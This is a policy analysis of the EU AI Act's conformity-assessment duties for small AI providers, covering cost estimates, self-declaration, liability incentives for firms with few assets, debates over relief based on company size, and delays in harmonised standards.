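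An employer has less reason to pay for a certified hiring tool if the harm falls only on rejected applicants who never find out. Much of the AI Act protects people other than the buyer, and buyers may not value that protection enough to cover its cost. Certification is also unlikely to increase demand much where customers can try a product cheaply or already know the supplier. Open developers who charge nothing can gain users from certification but no sales revenue.

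### Whether buyers would believe the mark

Most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own systems, so a careless firm can display the same mark as a careful one. Buyers learn something from the mark only if false declarations are risky. For most breaches of a provider's duties, the AI Act caps an SME's fine at €15 million or 3% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. For the twelve-person firm with a turnover of €1.5 million, the cap is €45,000, less than the hypothetical €60,000 it would save by skipping the assessment. Withdrawing its product could cost it far more, but authorities would first have to discover the problem.

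Buyers will also see little of the evidence behind the declaration. Civil society groups told Hacker and colleagues that very little of the documentation the Act requires becomes public. A small firm could show customers its test results voluntarily, and a harmonised standard would make those results easier to compare with a rival's.

Some buyers will probably also want private certificates, for example on information security. Employers and other organisations that use high-risk systems have their own duties under the Act, including monitoring and human oversight, so they will still have questions for their suppliers. If the questionnaires continue, a small firm will have to pay for the assessment as well as the work of answering them.

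### What AI buyers have done so far

Early evidence on how buyers behave comes from interviews that Hacker and colleagues held in September and October 2025. Some organisations had begun to mention compliance when buying AI, but often vaguely because there were no clear standards. Clients were increasingly turning to large providers because they assumed those providers' products were more compliant. Jungheinrich, a forklift maker, said that Microsoft and Adobe took their obligations seriously but that it still saw major shortcomings among small and mid-sized suppliers.

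Buyers would turn to large companies, as these clients did, if they cared about compliance and couldn't check it. Defenders of assessment can say that a credible certificate would help smaller suppliers. Critics can say that the law itself caused the shift by making clients nervous. Both may be right, and the interviews can't separate the two effects or show how much more a buyer would pay for a certified product.

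Careful firms had not yet gained much from complying, either. Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the company Empion, said that firms that took the Act seriously were at a clear disadvantage, because they spent heavily on compliance while others ignored the rules. No authorities existed yet to enforce them.

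## The case that duties should follow risk and not company size

Many consumer, labour and human rights organisations focus on the people AI systems affect, rather than on what assessment does to small developers. If a faulty screening tool rejects a qualified applicant, the applicant loses the same job whether three people or a multinational built the tool. These organisations conclude that both developers should meet the same requirements.

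The AI Act already ties most duties to risk. A small company that uses an off-the-shelf chatbot has far fewer duties than one that sells AI for hiring decisions (Euronews, 2026). Company size mainly affects how much paperwork a provider must produce and how large its fine can be. The 2026 dispute was about widening those concessions. Under the 2024 text, only microenterprises could use a simplified quality management system. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* describes the proposal to open that option to all SMEs. The final amendments also gave small mid-caps some of the relief that SMEs already had.

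### Who holds this view

The European consumer organisation BEUC wants high-risk systems to comply fully, whatever the provider's size. Its *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) points out that small mid-caps can affect very large numbers of people through credit scoring and recruitment. Yet BEUC would let "genuine SMEs" keep their existing privileges, which is hard to reconcile with its principle. The German consumer federation vzbv (2025) was more consistent, opposing weaker rules for both SMEs and mid-caps and asking the EU to help small firms with guidance, model clauses and practical tools.

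AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), which sets out the views of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, treats the Act as a product safety law concerned with a system's risk. It warns that relief for mid-caps could leave some high-risk systems without important quality checks. Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, made a similar argument in a statement that the Dutch human rights institute, College voor de Rechten van de Mens (2026), sent to the Dutch Senate. They accept that small firms shouldn't carry disproportionate paperwork. But they argue that relief based on size could weaken protection across the economy, because SMEs and mid-caps make up the overwhelming majority of European companies. The number of companies alone doesn't establish how widely protection would weaken, since a few large providers may serve most of the people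 affected.

Legislators mostly favoured relief based on company size. According to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, members backed extending SME measures to small mid-caps. Two parliamentary committees added a condition to the preamble that the extension should apply "where appropriate" and preserve the Act's level of protection, but their wording does not specify when relief would be inappropriate. The Green negotiator Kim van Sparrentak, quoted by Greens/EFA, complained that companies that "care about safety and did their homework" faced regulatory chaos, which is an objection more to unpredictable rules than to size-based relief.

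Among researchers, Eguiluz and colleagues defend duties based on risk, but they also count the Act's support for SMEs among its strengths.

Some opponents of lighter rules also object on competition grounds. BEUC says that extending SMEs' relief to mid-caps would expose SMEs to better-resourced rivals. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* warns that looser rules could entrench large foreign technology companies in markets they already dominate. If so, weakening the rules for everyone could hurt the small European firms it was meant to help.

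### Why the threat of lawsuits deters a small firm too little

People harmed by a small firm can sue it, but *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why the threat of a lawsuit is a poor incentive for care when a firm has few assets. A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it owes. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000.

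Suppose a firm with €1 million in assets sells a screening tool that could cause €50 million of harm, for instance by costing 5,000 applicants €10,000 each. If that happens, the firm loses at most its €1 million, and the applicants never recover the other €49 million.

Suppose this harm has a 2% chance of happening each year, and extra testing costing €200,000 a year would halve that chance. Testing prevents €500,000 of expected harm a year (1% of €50 million), so it is worth doing. But it cuts the firm's own expected damages by only €10,000 (1% of €1 million), so a firm that considers only its own costs won't test.

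In general, the best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x) × h

where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of harm at that level of care, and h is the size of the harm. A firm with assets y minimises x + p(x) × min(y, h) instead. When y is smaller than h, the firm takes too little care.

The problem is less severe if the firm owes damages only when it was negligent. Under strict liability, the firm pays whenever its product causes the harm, so testing halves its expected damages. Under a negligence rule that treats testing as proper care, testing eliminates them.

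| Firm's assets | Expected damages avoided by testing, strict liability | Expected damages avoided by testing, negligence |
|---|---|---|
| €1 million | €10,000 | €20,000 |
| €10 million | €100,000 | €200,000 |
| €20 million | €200,000 | €400,000 |
| €50 million | €500,000 | €1 million |

Under strict liability, testing pays for itself once the firm has €20 million in assets. Under negligence, the threshold is €10 million. The firm with €1 million doesn't test under either rule.

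Such a firm may also sell products it should have left off the market. If the untested tool earns €100,000 a year, the firm will sell it because it expects to pay only €20,000 in damages, even though the expected harm is €1 million.

One remedy Shavell discusses is to require safety measures before a firm may start a risky activity. For AI, this suggests checking small firms more closely than large ones before sale. That goes further than BEUC's demand for equal treatment, since a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes would need closer checks than one that can.

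Staff numbers are a poor guide to which firms could cause more harm than they can pay for. One of Shavell's examples is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. A multinational could also put a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets. A small firm with a low-risk product, however, can probably pay for any damage it does.

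Inability to pay is only one reason to regulate. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists three other considerations: whether victims would sue, what regulation and lawsuits cost to administer, and whether the authorities know as much about the risk as the firms do. For hiring tools, whether victims would sue may matter more than whether the firm could pay. Rejected applicants who never learn that the tool was at fault won't sue, so large firms also face too little pressure from lawsuits. The last consideration often favours liability, because a developer usually knows its own system better than a regulator does. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally best.

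Shavell's reasoning supports outside assessment more than self-declaration, because a firm with little to lose has less reason to check its own product honestly. The Commission proposed extending the lower maximum fines for SMEs to small mid-caps. For most breaches of a provider's duties, this would cut the maximum fine for a mid-cap with a turnover of €150 million from €15 million to €4.5 million. BEUC argued that such reductions weaken the incentive to invest in compliance.

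### Firms that split, stay small or need few staff

Relief based on company size gives firms a reason to stay below the limit. Suppose a firm with 249 employees would pay €150,000 more a year for compliance if it lost its SME status, and each new employee adds €20,000 to its annual profit. Hiring one more person would leave it €130,000 a year worse off, and it would have to hire eight at once to come out ahead.

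A European Parliament (2026) report on similar relief in data protection and other laws calls this a "cliff-effect" and cites it as a reason to include small mid-caps. Including them moves the cliff to a higher number of employees without removing it. The limit may also keep rising. Agence Europe's *New wave of EU simplifications for small mid-cap companies approved* reports that negotiators working on those laws raised the ceiling from 750 employees to 1,000. About a fifth of small mid-caps were SMEs three years earlier, so the existing SME limit doesn't stop every firm from growing, but this figure doesn't measure how many firms limited their growth to stay under it.

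A company can't easily qualify as small by splitting in two, because the size limits apply to the whole group. BEUC (2026) notes that the Council's negotiating text allowed simplified quality systems only for SMEs without partner or linked enterprises. A large company could still leave a risky product to a small supplier it doesn't own.

Small teams with a wide reach are a more serious difficulty for rules based on company size. Making and installing thousands of lifts takes many workers, but a few people can adapt a large company's openly available model and sell the result to thousands of customers. A firm with 200 employees, €40 million in assets and a turnover of €500 million would still be an SME, because its assets are below the limit. Some laws on the most capable models use thresholds for computing power or revenue instead.

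### What supporters of size relief can reply

The total harm a system causes depends on how many people it affects as well as on what it does. Suppose an assessment costs €60,000 a year and saves one applicant in a thousand from a wrongful rejection that would cost them €2,000. The assessment would prevent €40,000 of harm a year at a small firm that screens 20,000 applicants, which is less than it costs. It would prevent €4 million at a multinational that screens two million. A rule that makes sense for the multinational may therefore be wasteful for the small firm.

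Human rights bodies can answer that an applicant's right to fair treatment doesn't depend on how many other people the same tool screens. Even the financial argument is based on the number of people affected, so it supports relief for rarely used systems more than relief for firms with few staff.

Legislators could also deal with the judgment-proof problem by requiring insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person would pay $1,000 on average. Insurance covering $500,000 would cost $5,000, so the person would bear more of the $10,000 in expected harm. If the insurer can see how careful its customers are, it can charge careful ones less. If it can't, insurance may make people less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes.

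Full insurance for the hypothetical screening firm would cost €1 million a year without testing and €500,000 with it, even if the insurer made no profit. The saving would give the firm a strong reason to spend €200,000 on testing, but a firm with only €1 million in assets might not be able to afford either premium. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can exclude people whose activity would be worth more than the harm it risks, for instance because they couldn't afford the premium until the activity earned money. Requiring minimum assets can exclude them too. An AI insurer would want evidence before offering a discount, so the small firm might have to pay for an assessment anyway.

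The most practical reply is that regulators can reduce paperwork without weakening requirements. A twelve-person firm can describe its design and tests in a shorter file than a multinational with several development teams, and still meet the same standards for accuracy and human oversight. *Digital Omnibus*, from the EESC, the EU's advisory body for employers, workers and civil society groups, supports both duties tailored to actual risk and simpler rules for small firms.

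A firm can leave out a duplicate form without reducing anyone's protection, but leaving out the procedure for investigating complaints might reduce it. After the May 2026 deal on the amendments, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (2026) wrote in *AI Omnibus* that the Commission had yet to explain what "simplified" would mean. It feared that systems from many more companies would get less scrutiny.

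The EU's approach to data protection records combines size with risk. Under the Parliament report's version, firms below the size limit would have to keep records only of data processing likely to pose a high risk to people. Liberties' *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* still objects that this would free many companies from record-keeping because of their size alone. If the AI Act worked the same way, small firms would lose their relief for most of the systems that need a conformity assessment, since those are high-risk by definition.

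### Where the disagreement is about facts

Evidence can't settle whether an applicant's protection should depend on how many other people use the same tool. It can help with these questions:

- How much does conformity assessment cost, and how much of that cost is fixed?
- Does self-declaration spare small developers most of the burden, and do makers who assess themselves do it honestly?
- Are there enough notified bodies to assess small firms' products without long delays?
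- Does comparison with an existing product make entry easier for newcomers, or does it mainly reward firms that copy established designs?
- Have compliance costs reduced the number of firms in markets that already have such rules, and has liability kept medical devices safe?
- How many open developers and small model makers do the rules actually reach?
- Can simpler procedures reduce the burden on small firms without letting more harmful products onto the market?

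## What compliance costs, and how much of it is fixed

The €60,000 assessment in the earlier examples was hypothetical. Published forecasts for the AI Act range from about €6,000 for one system to €4 million for one 150-person firm, mainly because they cover different things. Some cover the work on a single system, others add the cost of building a quality management system, and one scales the cost of a single system up to a firm's whole revenue.

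### The cost of one system

The most widely reused figures come from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the European Commission funded. They imagined an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop and estimated the cost of meeting five requirements the Commission was then considering. They listed the tasks each requirement involved, such as checking data or holding meetings, and used a German government table to estimate the time needed. They valued that time at €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector, and added the cost of purchases and extra staff.

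When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it counted only three of the five requirements as costs for an ordinary developer.

| Requirement | Cost per system | Did the Commission count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, because it falls mostly on the system's user |
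| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No, because careful developers already do this work |
| Total | €29,277 | €10,780 |

The Commission then assumed that developers would do about a third of the remaining work even without a law, which lowered its estimate to €6,000–€7,000. Leaving out robustness and accuracy is reasonable for a firm that already tests its product thoroughly, but a start-up that doesn't would have to pay for that work as well.

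The total of €29,277 also depends on the hourly rate of €32. Experts at a workshop for the study said this rate was too low for AI specialists, but Renda and colleagues kept it because those experts worked in richer countries. At €64 an hour, the total would rise to about €53,000.

Almost none of this cost depends on sales. The clearest exception is the €960 for time spent answering customers' questions.

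### The cost of a quality management system

A firm without a quality management system faces much higher costs. Renda and colleagues based their estimate on interviews with one expert, Koen Cobbaert of Philips, who described a 100-person firm bringing one medical device to market. Six of the 11 respondents to a survey at the workshop considered these figures the most realistic.

The table sorts the costs by what triggers them. The last column removes the notified body's charges, to approximate self-declaration.

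| Type of cost | What it covers | With a notified body | Without its charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off, for the firm | Quality and information security systems, training, paperwork, first audits | €180,000 to €292,550 | €114,900 to €194,900 |
| One-off, for each system | Technical documentation and its review | €13,000 to €37,500 | €10,000 to €30,000 |
| Every year | One full-time employee and an annual audit | €71,400 | €62,400 |

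To adapt the figures to smaller firms, Renda and colleagues assumed that half of most one-off costs are fixed and half grow with the number of staff, and that yearly costs are entirely fixed. On these assumptions, a 12-person firm would spend between €179,000 and €256,000 in the first year with a notified body, or between €132,000 and €188,000 without one. It has about an eighth of the larger firm's staff but would pay roughly two-thirds as much. That result depends heavily on the half-and-half split, which is not based on data.

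The Commission's figure of €6,000 to €7,000 includes none of this. The Commission assumed that firms needing a notified body would already have a quality management system. It expected firms that assess themselves to have no outside verification costs, but they also need a quality management system.

### Four totals for the same firm

In *The AI Act*, a 2022 paper from the consulting firm Intellera, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues estimated an SME's total compliance cost. They modelled an AI developer with 150 staff, €23.2 million in revenue and about €3.45 million in research and development spending. The estimates ranged from €229,444 to about €4 million, depending on the method.

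| Method | Total | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| €29,277 for every €170,000 of revenue, plus one assessment | about €4 million | 17.3% |
| €29,277 for every €170,000 of R&D spending, plus one assessment | €611,000 | 2.7% |
| Software subscriptions, 4% of R&D spending and one assessment | €301,200 | 1.3% |
| The same, with free help from publicly funded innovation hubs | €229,444 | 1.0% |

The first method assumes the firm spent all its revenue developing a new high-risk system. Compliance would then take the equivalent of 71 full-time employees, nearly half the firm's workforce. Pellegrino and colleagues prefer the third method.

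The third method has problems too. It includes €71,400 a year for quality management software, but Renda and colleagues, the source of that figure, used it for an annual audit and the salary of one full-time employee. The 4% of R&D spending is the midpoint of an assumed range of 2% to 6%, which would put the total between €232,200 and €370,200. The third and fourth methods also leave out the one-off setup cost, and none of the four includes the cost of the risk management system that the Act requires.

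The €4 million figure, the most alarming of the estimates, gives little support to the claim that compliance hurts small firms more than large ones. Apart from one assessment costing €16,800, the estimated cost is proportional to revenue. A company with ten times the revenue would pay almost ten times as much, so the cost would be about 17% of revenue for both.

### The savings forecast in 2025

In its amending proposal of November 2025, the European Commission forecast savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million for businesses, public authorities and others. Eunews (2025) reported estimated savings of at least €225 million a year from easier rules for SMEs and small mid-caps, including simpler technical documentation. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment of the amendments. It relied mainly on internal analysis, often building on its work from 2021, but it also consulted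 businesses, including through a panel to which 106 SMEs responded.

These savings are hard to reconcile with the Commission's 2021 forecast that high-risk systems would cost all their providers together between €100 million and €500 million by 2025, plus about €100 million for verification. Saving €225 million a year would exceed the whole cost at the low end of that range. Either the forecast was too low or the two calculations count different things. Some of the wider savings come from duties unrelated to conformity assessment, such as a requirement to make staff competent in using AI, which applied well beyond high-risk systems.

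Neither figure tells a small firm how much it would save, since that also depends on how many firms share the total.

### What device makers report spending

Makers of medical devices already work with notified bodies, so they can report what they have spent. MedTech Europe's *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024) covers 138 makers of medical devices and 73 makers of diagnostic tests, although far fewer answered the questions on cost. Among those that did, 90% of first-year spending went on staff time for documents and quality management systems, 7% on notified-body fees and 3% on yearly upkeep.

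For medical devices, fees for one quality system certificate and one technical documentation certificate averaged about €313,000 in total. The average staff cost was about €3.9 million. Renda and colleagues had forecast one-off notified-body charges of €68,100 to €105,150 for their 100-person firm, at most about a third of the average device fees. But one certificate can cover dozens of devices, and device makers must collect clinical evidence that a CV-screening tool doesn't need, so the averages are a poor guide to what an AI developer will pay. They do suggest that forecasts made before a law applies can be much too low.

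MedTech Europe, a trade association, wants cheaper certification, so it has an interest in showing high costs. It is less clear why it would exaggerate the share spent on staff. Each average staff cost is based on data from at most 34 manufacturers, and some of the hours may overlap with other work.

If the breakdown is roughly right, discounts on notified-body fees can't help small firms much. Halving the fees would cut the first-year cost by 3.5%. Over five years, certification and recertification fees make up about 16% of the total, so halving them would save about 8%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the upkeep figures also include payments to notified bodies. Even if all upkeep went to them, fees would make up only about a quarter of the five-year cost.

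Fees make up a larger share of costs in the forecast by Renda and colleagues. For a 12-person firm using a notified body, they would be about 26% of first-year costs, so halving them would save about 13%. The many AI providers that will assess themselves would save nothing from a discount on these fees. Shorter documentation and simpler quality systems would reduce staff time, which costs more than fees in both sets of figures.

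### What a second system costs

Large firms gain if they can reuse work from one system on the next. In the quality system figures, the 100-person firm makes a one-off outlay of €193,000 to €330,050 for its first product with a notified body. A second product adds only €13,000 to €37,500, because the firm has already built its quality management system and passed its first audit. The firm must still do the work on data, testing and user information for each system, which costs up to €29,277 each time.

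The Commission argued in 2021 that large companies would gain little in this way, because most of the extra fixed costs recur with each new application. That is largely true of the costs it counted. A large company must still check the training data for each of its systems, though it can share some staff between them, such as the data officer that Renda and colleagues included. The argument fails for the quality management system, which the Commission's estimate left out.

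Fees for certifying medical devices follow a similar pattern. MedTech Europe found that notified bodies charged about €72,000 for a quality system certificate covering one or two devices and €192,000 for one covering at least 100. A maker with two devices therefore pays €36,000 per device, while a maker with 100 pays €1,920. The number of devices explained only a little of the variation in fees between manufacturers, so an individual firm's saving may be smaller or larger.

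Of the manufacturers that responded, 77% said assessments went faster after their first technical documentation certificate. They reported no significant improvement for later quality system applications. This gives some support to the claim that established firms learn to comply more efficiently, but it measures time, not money.

### Two firms compared

The 12-person firm from the earlier example has one CV-screening tool and annual revenue of €1.5 million. Suppose a large company has ten high-risk systems and annual revenue of €500 million, and both firms are allowed to assess their own products.

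The low estimate uses the top of the Commission's 2021 range, €7,000 per system, and assumes both firms already have a suitable quality management system. The high estimate uses €29,277 per system and adds the upper cost of building a quality management system from scratch, without a notified body. For the large company, it assumes firm-wide costs ten times those of the 100-person firm, including ten full-time compliance staff.

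| | 12-person firm | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | €7,000 (0.5% of revenue) | €70,000 (0.01%) |
| High estimate, first year | €217,000 (14.5%) | €3.2 million (0.6%) |
| High estimate, each later year | €75,000 (5.0%) | €752,000 (0.15%) |

Whichever estimate is used, the small firm pays between 23 and 33 times as much as the large company relative to revenue. This is mainly because the large company earns €50 million per system, compared with €1.5 million for the small firm. On the low estimate, the two would pay the same share of revenue only if the large company needed 333 systems to earn what it does now.

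The gap in compliance costs between firms matters more when those costs take a larger share of revenue. A cost of 0.5% of revenue is unlikely to decide whether a firm stays in the market, even if its rival pays almost nothing, but a cost of 14.5% could easily exceed a year's profit.

Much of the high estimate comes from the full-time compliance employee, who would make up a twelfth of the small firm's staff. If an existing employee did the job one day a week instead, the annual cost after the first year would fall from €75,000 to about €25,000, or 1.7% of revenue. In the earlier example, a trusted certificate let the unknown firm charge each employer €1,100 more a year. With 40 customers, that would bring in €44,000 a year, enough to cover the part-time cost but not the full-time one. The firm would also have to recover about €142,000 in one-off costs from the first year.

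### What nobody has measured

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so nobody has measured what compliance costs in practice. Firms can record what they spend on preparation, but that spending is a poor guide to the final cost while standards are missing.

The most useful missing number is probably the share of small developers that already have a quality management system. A firm that sells to hospitals or banks may have one because its customers expect it, which would put its costs closer to the low estimate. A start-up selling its first hiring tool is less likely to have one.

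The value of the Act's simplified procedures is also unknown. In its 2025 proposal, the Commission promised guidelines on which parts of the quality management system smaller firms may simplify. If the guidelines let a 12-person firm spend one day a week on compliance instead of hiring a full-time employee, the firm would save about €50,000 a year.

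## Whether self-declaration spares small developers

Most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own products, so they won't have to pay a notified body or wait for one. For a 12-person firm, the quality-system estimates by Renda and colleagues suggest that self-assessment saves about a quarter of the first-year cost. The firm still has to do the rest of the work, and its difficulty depends largely on technical standards, most of which aren't ready.

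### What the provider still has to do

Annex VI of the AI Act describes internal control as three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. It then verifies that its development process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation.

The firm has to build the quality system and write the technical documentation before it can check anything. Article 17 lists 13 things the quality system must cover, including testing, data management, record-keeping and who is responsible for what. The firm with the CV-screening tool would have to write down, for example, who approves a retrained model and which tests the model must pass first. The technical documentation explains how the tool works, what data it was trained on, how accurate it is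 for different groups and what has changed since earlier versions. A small firm may use a simplified form for this documentation.

The firm then compares the file with each requirement. Article 9 requires a process for finding and reducing risks, Article 10 sets conditions for the data, and Article 12 requires the tool to log events automatically. Article 13 requires usable instructions for employers, and Article 14 requires that a person be able to overrule the ranking. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

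After signing the declaration, adding the CE mark and registering the tool, the firm must keep the documentation for ten years and collect information on how the tool performs in use. It must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning about them.

| Task | Self-declaration | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Build the quality management system | Provider | Provider |
| Write the technical documentation | Provider | Provider |
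| Check the quality system against Article 17 | Provider | Notified body |
| Check the file against Articles 8 to 15 | Provider | Notified body |
| Audit the quality system in later years | No outside audit | Notified body |
| Sign the declaration, add the CE mark, register | Provider | Provider |
| Monitor the system and report serious incidents | Provider | Provider |

Self-declaration differs from assessment by a notified body only in the checks and audits, and a careful firm would do its own checks before paying a notified body to repeat them. Self-declaration still removes the application, the fees and the wait, but it also removes an expert reader who might have spotted a mistake. Jacobs and colleagues note that notified bodies must be competent, independent and impartial. Annex VI, however, sets no qualifications for the person who checks the firm's own work, who in a 12-person firm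 may also have written the file.

### Why so much depends on standards

Article 10 requires "sufficiently representative" data and Article 15 an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but neither sets a numerical threshold. Suppose the CV-screening tool recognises 84% of suitable men and 79% of suitable women. The firm has to decide whether the five-percentage-point gap is acceptable, and defend that decision if an authority asks. A harmonised standard could specify how to measure the gap and what to do about it, and a firm that followed the standard would be presumed to conform.

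Without standards, each firm has to interpret the law alone. If a legal opinion on each of Articles 9 to 15 cost €5,000, the €35,000 total would be 2.3% of the 12-person firm's turnover, but 0.007% for a company with a turnover of €500 million. The larger company could also reuse much of the advice for its other systems.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. EPRS reports that CEN and CENELEC missed both that deadline and an extension to August 2025. The first standard to appear was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it supports compliance with Article 17 and applies to every sector. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Following the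 standard brought a presumption of conformity only from that date. The other standards were still in development.

The CV-screening firm therefore has a standard for the first of its three checks but not for the second, which concerns the tool itself. It could follow EN 18286 fully and still not know whether its five-point gap is acceptable.

Firms that prepared early may have followed the wrong standard. Certification bodies already offer certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. In reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry opened in September 2025, the European Commission said it had found this standard unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act, partly because it defines risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation, while the Act deals with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A small firm that paid for a certificate can probably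 reuse some of the paperwork, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity.

The Commission also told the Ombudsman that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, but that it was not planning common specifications at the time. Guidance would help small firms understand the law, but it wouldn't carry a presumption of conformity.

### Who writes the standards

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the AI standards. It doesn't publish its members' employers, and estimates of its make-up conflict. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified, mostly through LinkedIn, 143 people who appeared to be members. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 16% came from universities and think tanks, and 9% from civil society.

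The Commission told the campaign group in January 2025 that industry still made up the majority of the committee. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts accounted for more than half of the members. Part of the difference may come from how consultants are counted. If the 24 consultants count as independents, the companies' share of the campaign group's sample falls to 38%. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whom they represent, so neither count is enough to determine how much influence companies have.

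Membership is also a poor guide to who writes the standards. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. National delegations hold the votes, and a multinational can join the national standards body in each country where it has a branch. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation said that following the work and attending the meetings is a full-time job. A 12-person firm would have to assign a twelfth of its staff to it.

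Companies that help write a standard can shape it around what they already do. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, said that firms submit their internal policies as drafting material because a standard close to those policies is easier for them to follow. Such a standard would cost these firms little to meet but could cost a newcomer much more, which fits Salop and Scheffman's account of how firms raise their rivals' costs. But the campaign group mainly complains that large technology companies want light standards that are hard to enforce. Such standards would weaken protection but would also be cheaper for small firms.

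Small Business Standards represents small firms on the committee. The association receives about €1.65 million a year from the EU for its work on standards of all kinds, and it leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. It can't vote on the final texts, but its position makes it hard to argue that large companies control the drafting outright.

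The dispute over how openly the EU develops its AI standards continues. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What standards cost and how the EU may change them

Buying the standards is a minor expense for a company. The German standards body DIN (2026) sells the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. Ten standards at that price would cost about €1,500, or 0.1% of the 12-person firm's turnover. For a volunteer who earns nothing from a project, €1,500 may be too much.

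That cost may disappear. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law that would make such standards free to read in dedicated repositories. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the proposal would also set clearer deadlines, let interim documents support conformity until full standards are ready, and strengthen standards bodies' duty to involve small firms. The Commission expects the average time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four.

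If the standards took six years from the May 2023 request, they would be ready in May 2029, after both of the AI Act's postponed deadlines. Finishing in four years, in May 2027, would give Annex III providers about seven months to apply them. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal, so it may come too late to help with the first assessments.

Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology. Small Business Standards and two other small-business groups were more cautious. In a statement published as EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), they welcomed the prospect of an earlier presumption of conformity but warned that somebody has to pay for free access to standards, and that the money shouldn't come from the budget that lets small firms' experts sit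 on the committees. Most small companies would lose out if it did, since free standards would save them little and an unsuitable standard could cost them a lot.

### A trial self-certification

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried assessing their own AI system before the harmonised standards were ready. The system recognises emotions in faces and comes from an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression. They instead used a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, a long questionnaire that covers six aspects of trustworthiness, and assessed two of those aspects, reliability and fairness.

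The researchers rebuilt the original model and tested it. It chose the right emotion out of four in about 54% of cases, which had looked acceptable. But its average confidence was only 27%, barely above the 25% it would have if it were guessing. The training images also came with no information on age, sex or race, so nobody could check whether the model was fair.

The researchers then designed a larger model, added images from another dataset and labelled each image by demographic group. The new model was right in 68% of cases, above the assessment's 60% minimum, and its average confidence rose to 79%. The accuracy figures for the old and new models come from different data, so the true improvement may be larger or smaller than 14 percentage points. The researchers concluded that the new model met the catalogue's criteria for both aspects.

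The exercise revealed faults that the earlier documentation had missed, which is good evidence that a careful developer can improve a product by assessing it. But covering two of the six aspects took a great deal of work. The researchers didn't set up a quality management system or carry out the Act's procedure, and they stress that passing the catalogue doesn't amount to legal compliance.

An outside assessor might have disagreed with how the researchers handled older people. The model was right for only 46% of faces of people aged 70 or over, against more than 68% for younger people. The researchers couldn't find more training images of older people, and decided the gap was acceptable because older people weren't the installation's main audience. They reported this openly and said other uses would require a fix. A firm with a sales deadline could reason the same way about a group of job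 applicants, and the public might never see its figures.

### Free tools that check compliance

A small firm that can't afford a lawyer may turn to an online tool that assesses systems against the AI Act. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found 45 such tools and studied 12 in detail. They ran six scenarios, including a CV-screening tool, through the eight checkers that use questionnaires, and analysed the resulting 48 reports.

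The reports were often vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely", compared with about 13% to 23% in collections of mostly scientific text. Some hedging is reasonable, since the law depends on facts that a questionnaire doesn't collect. The reports also gave little practical help. On average, 84% of a report's sentences with words such as "must" or "should" gave no instruction a developer could carry out. Most of these named a legal duty without explaining how to meet it.

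Ten of the 12 checkers covered whether a system is high-risk. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, the requirements that a self-declaring provider has to check. The European Commission's checker covered none of them, and neither did one with an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. The CV-screening firm can use these tools to find out that it has to do an assessment, but they are little help in doing it.

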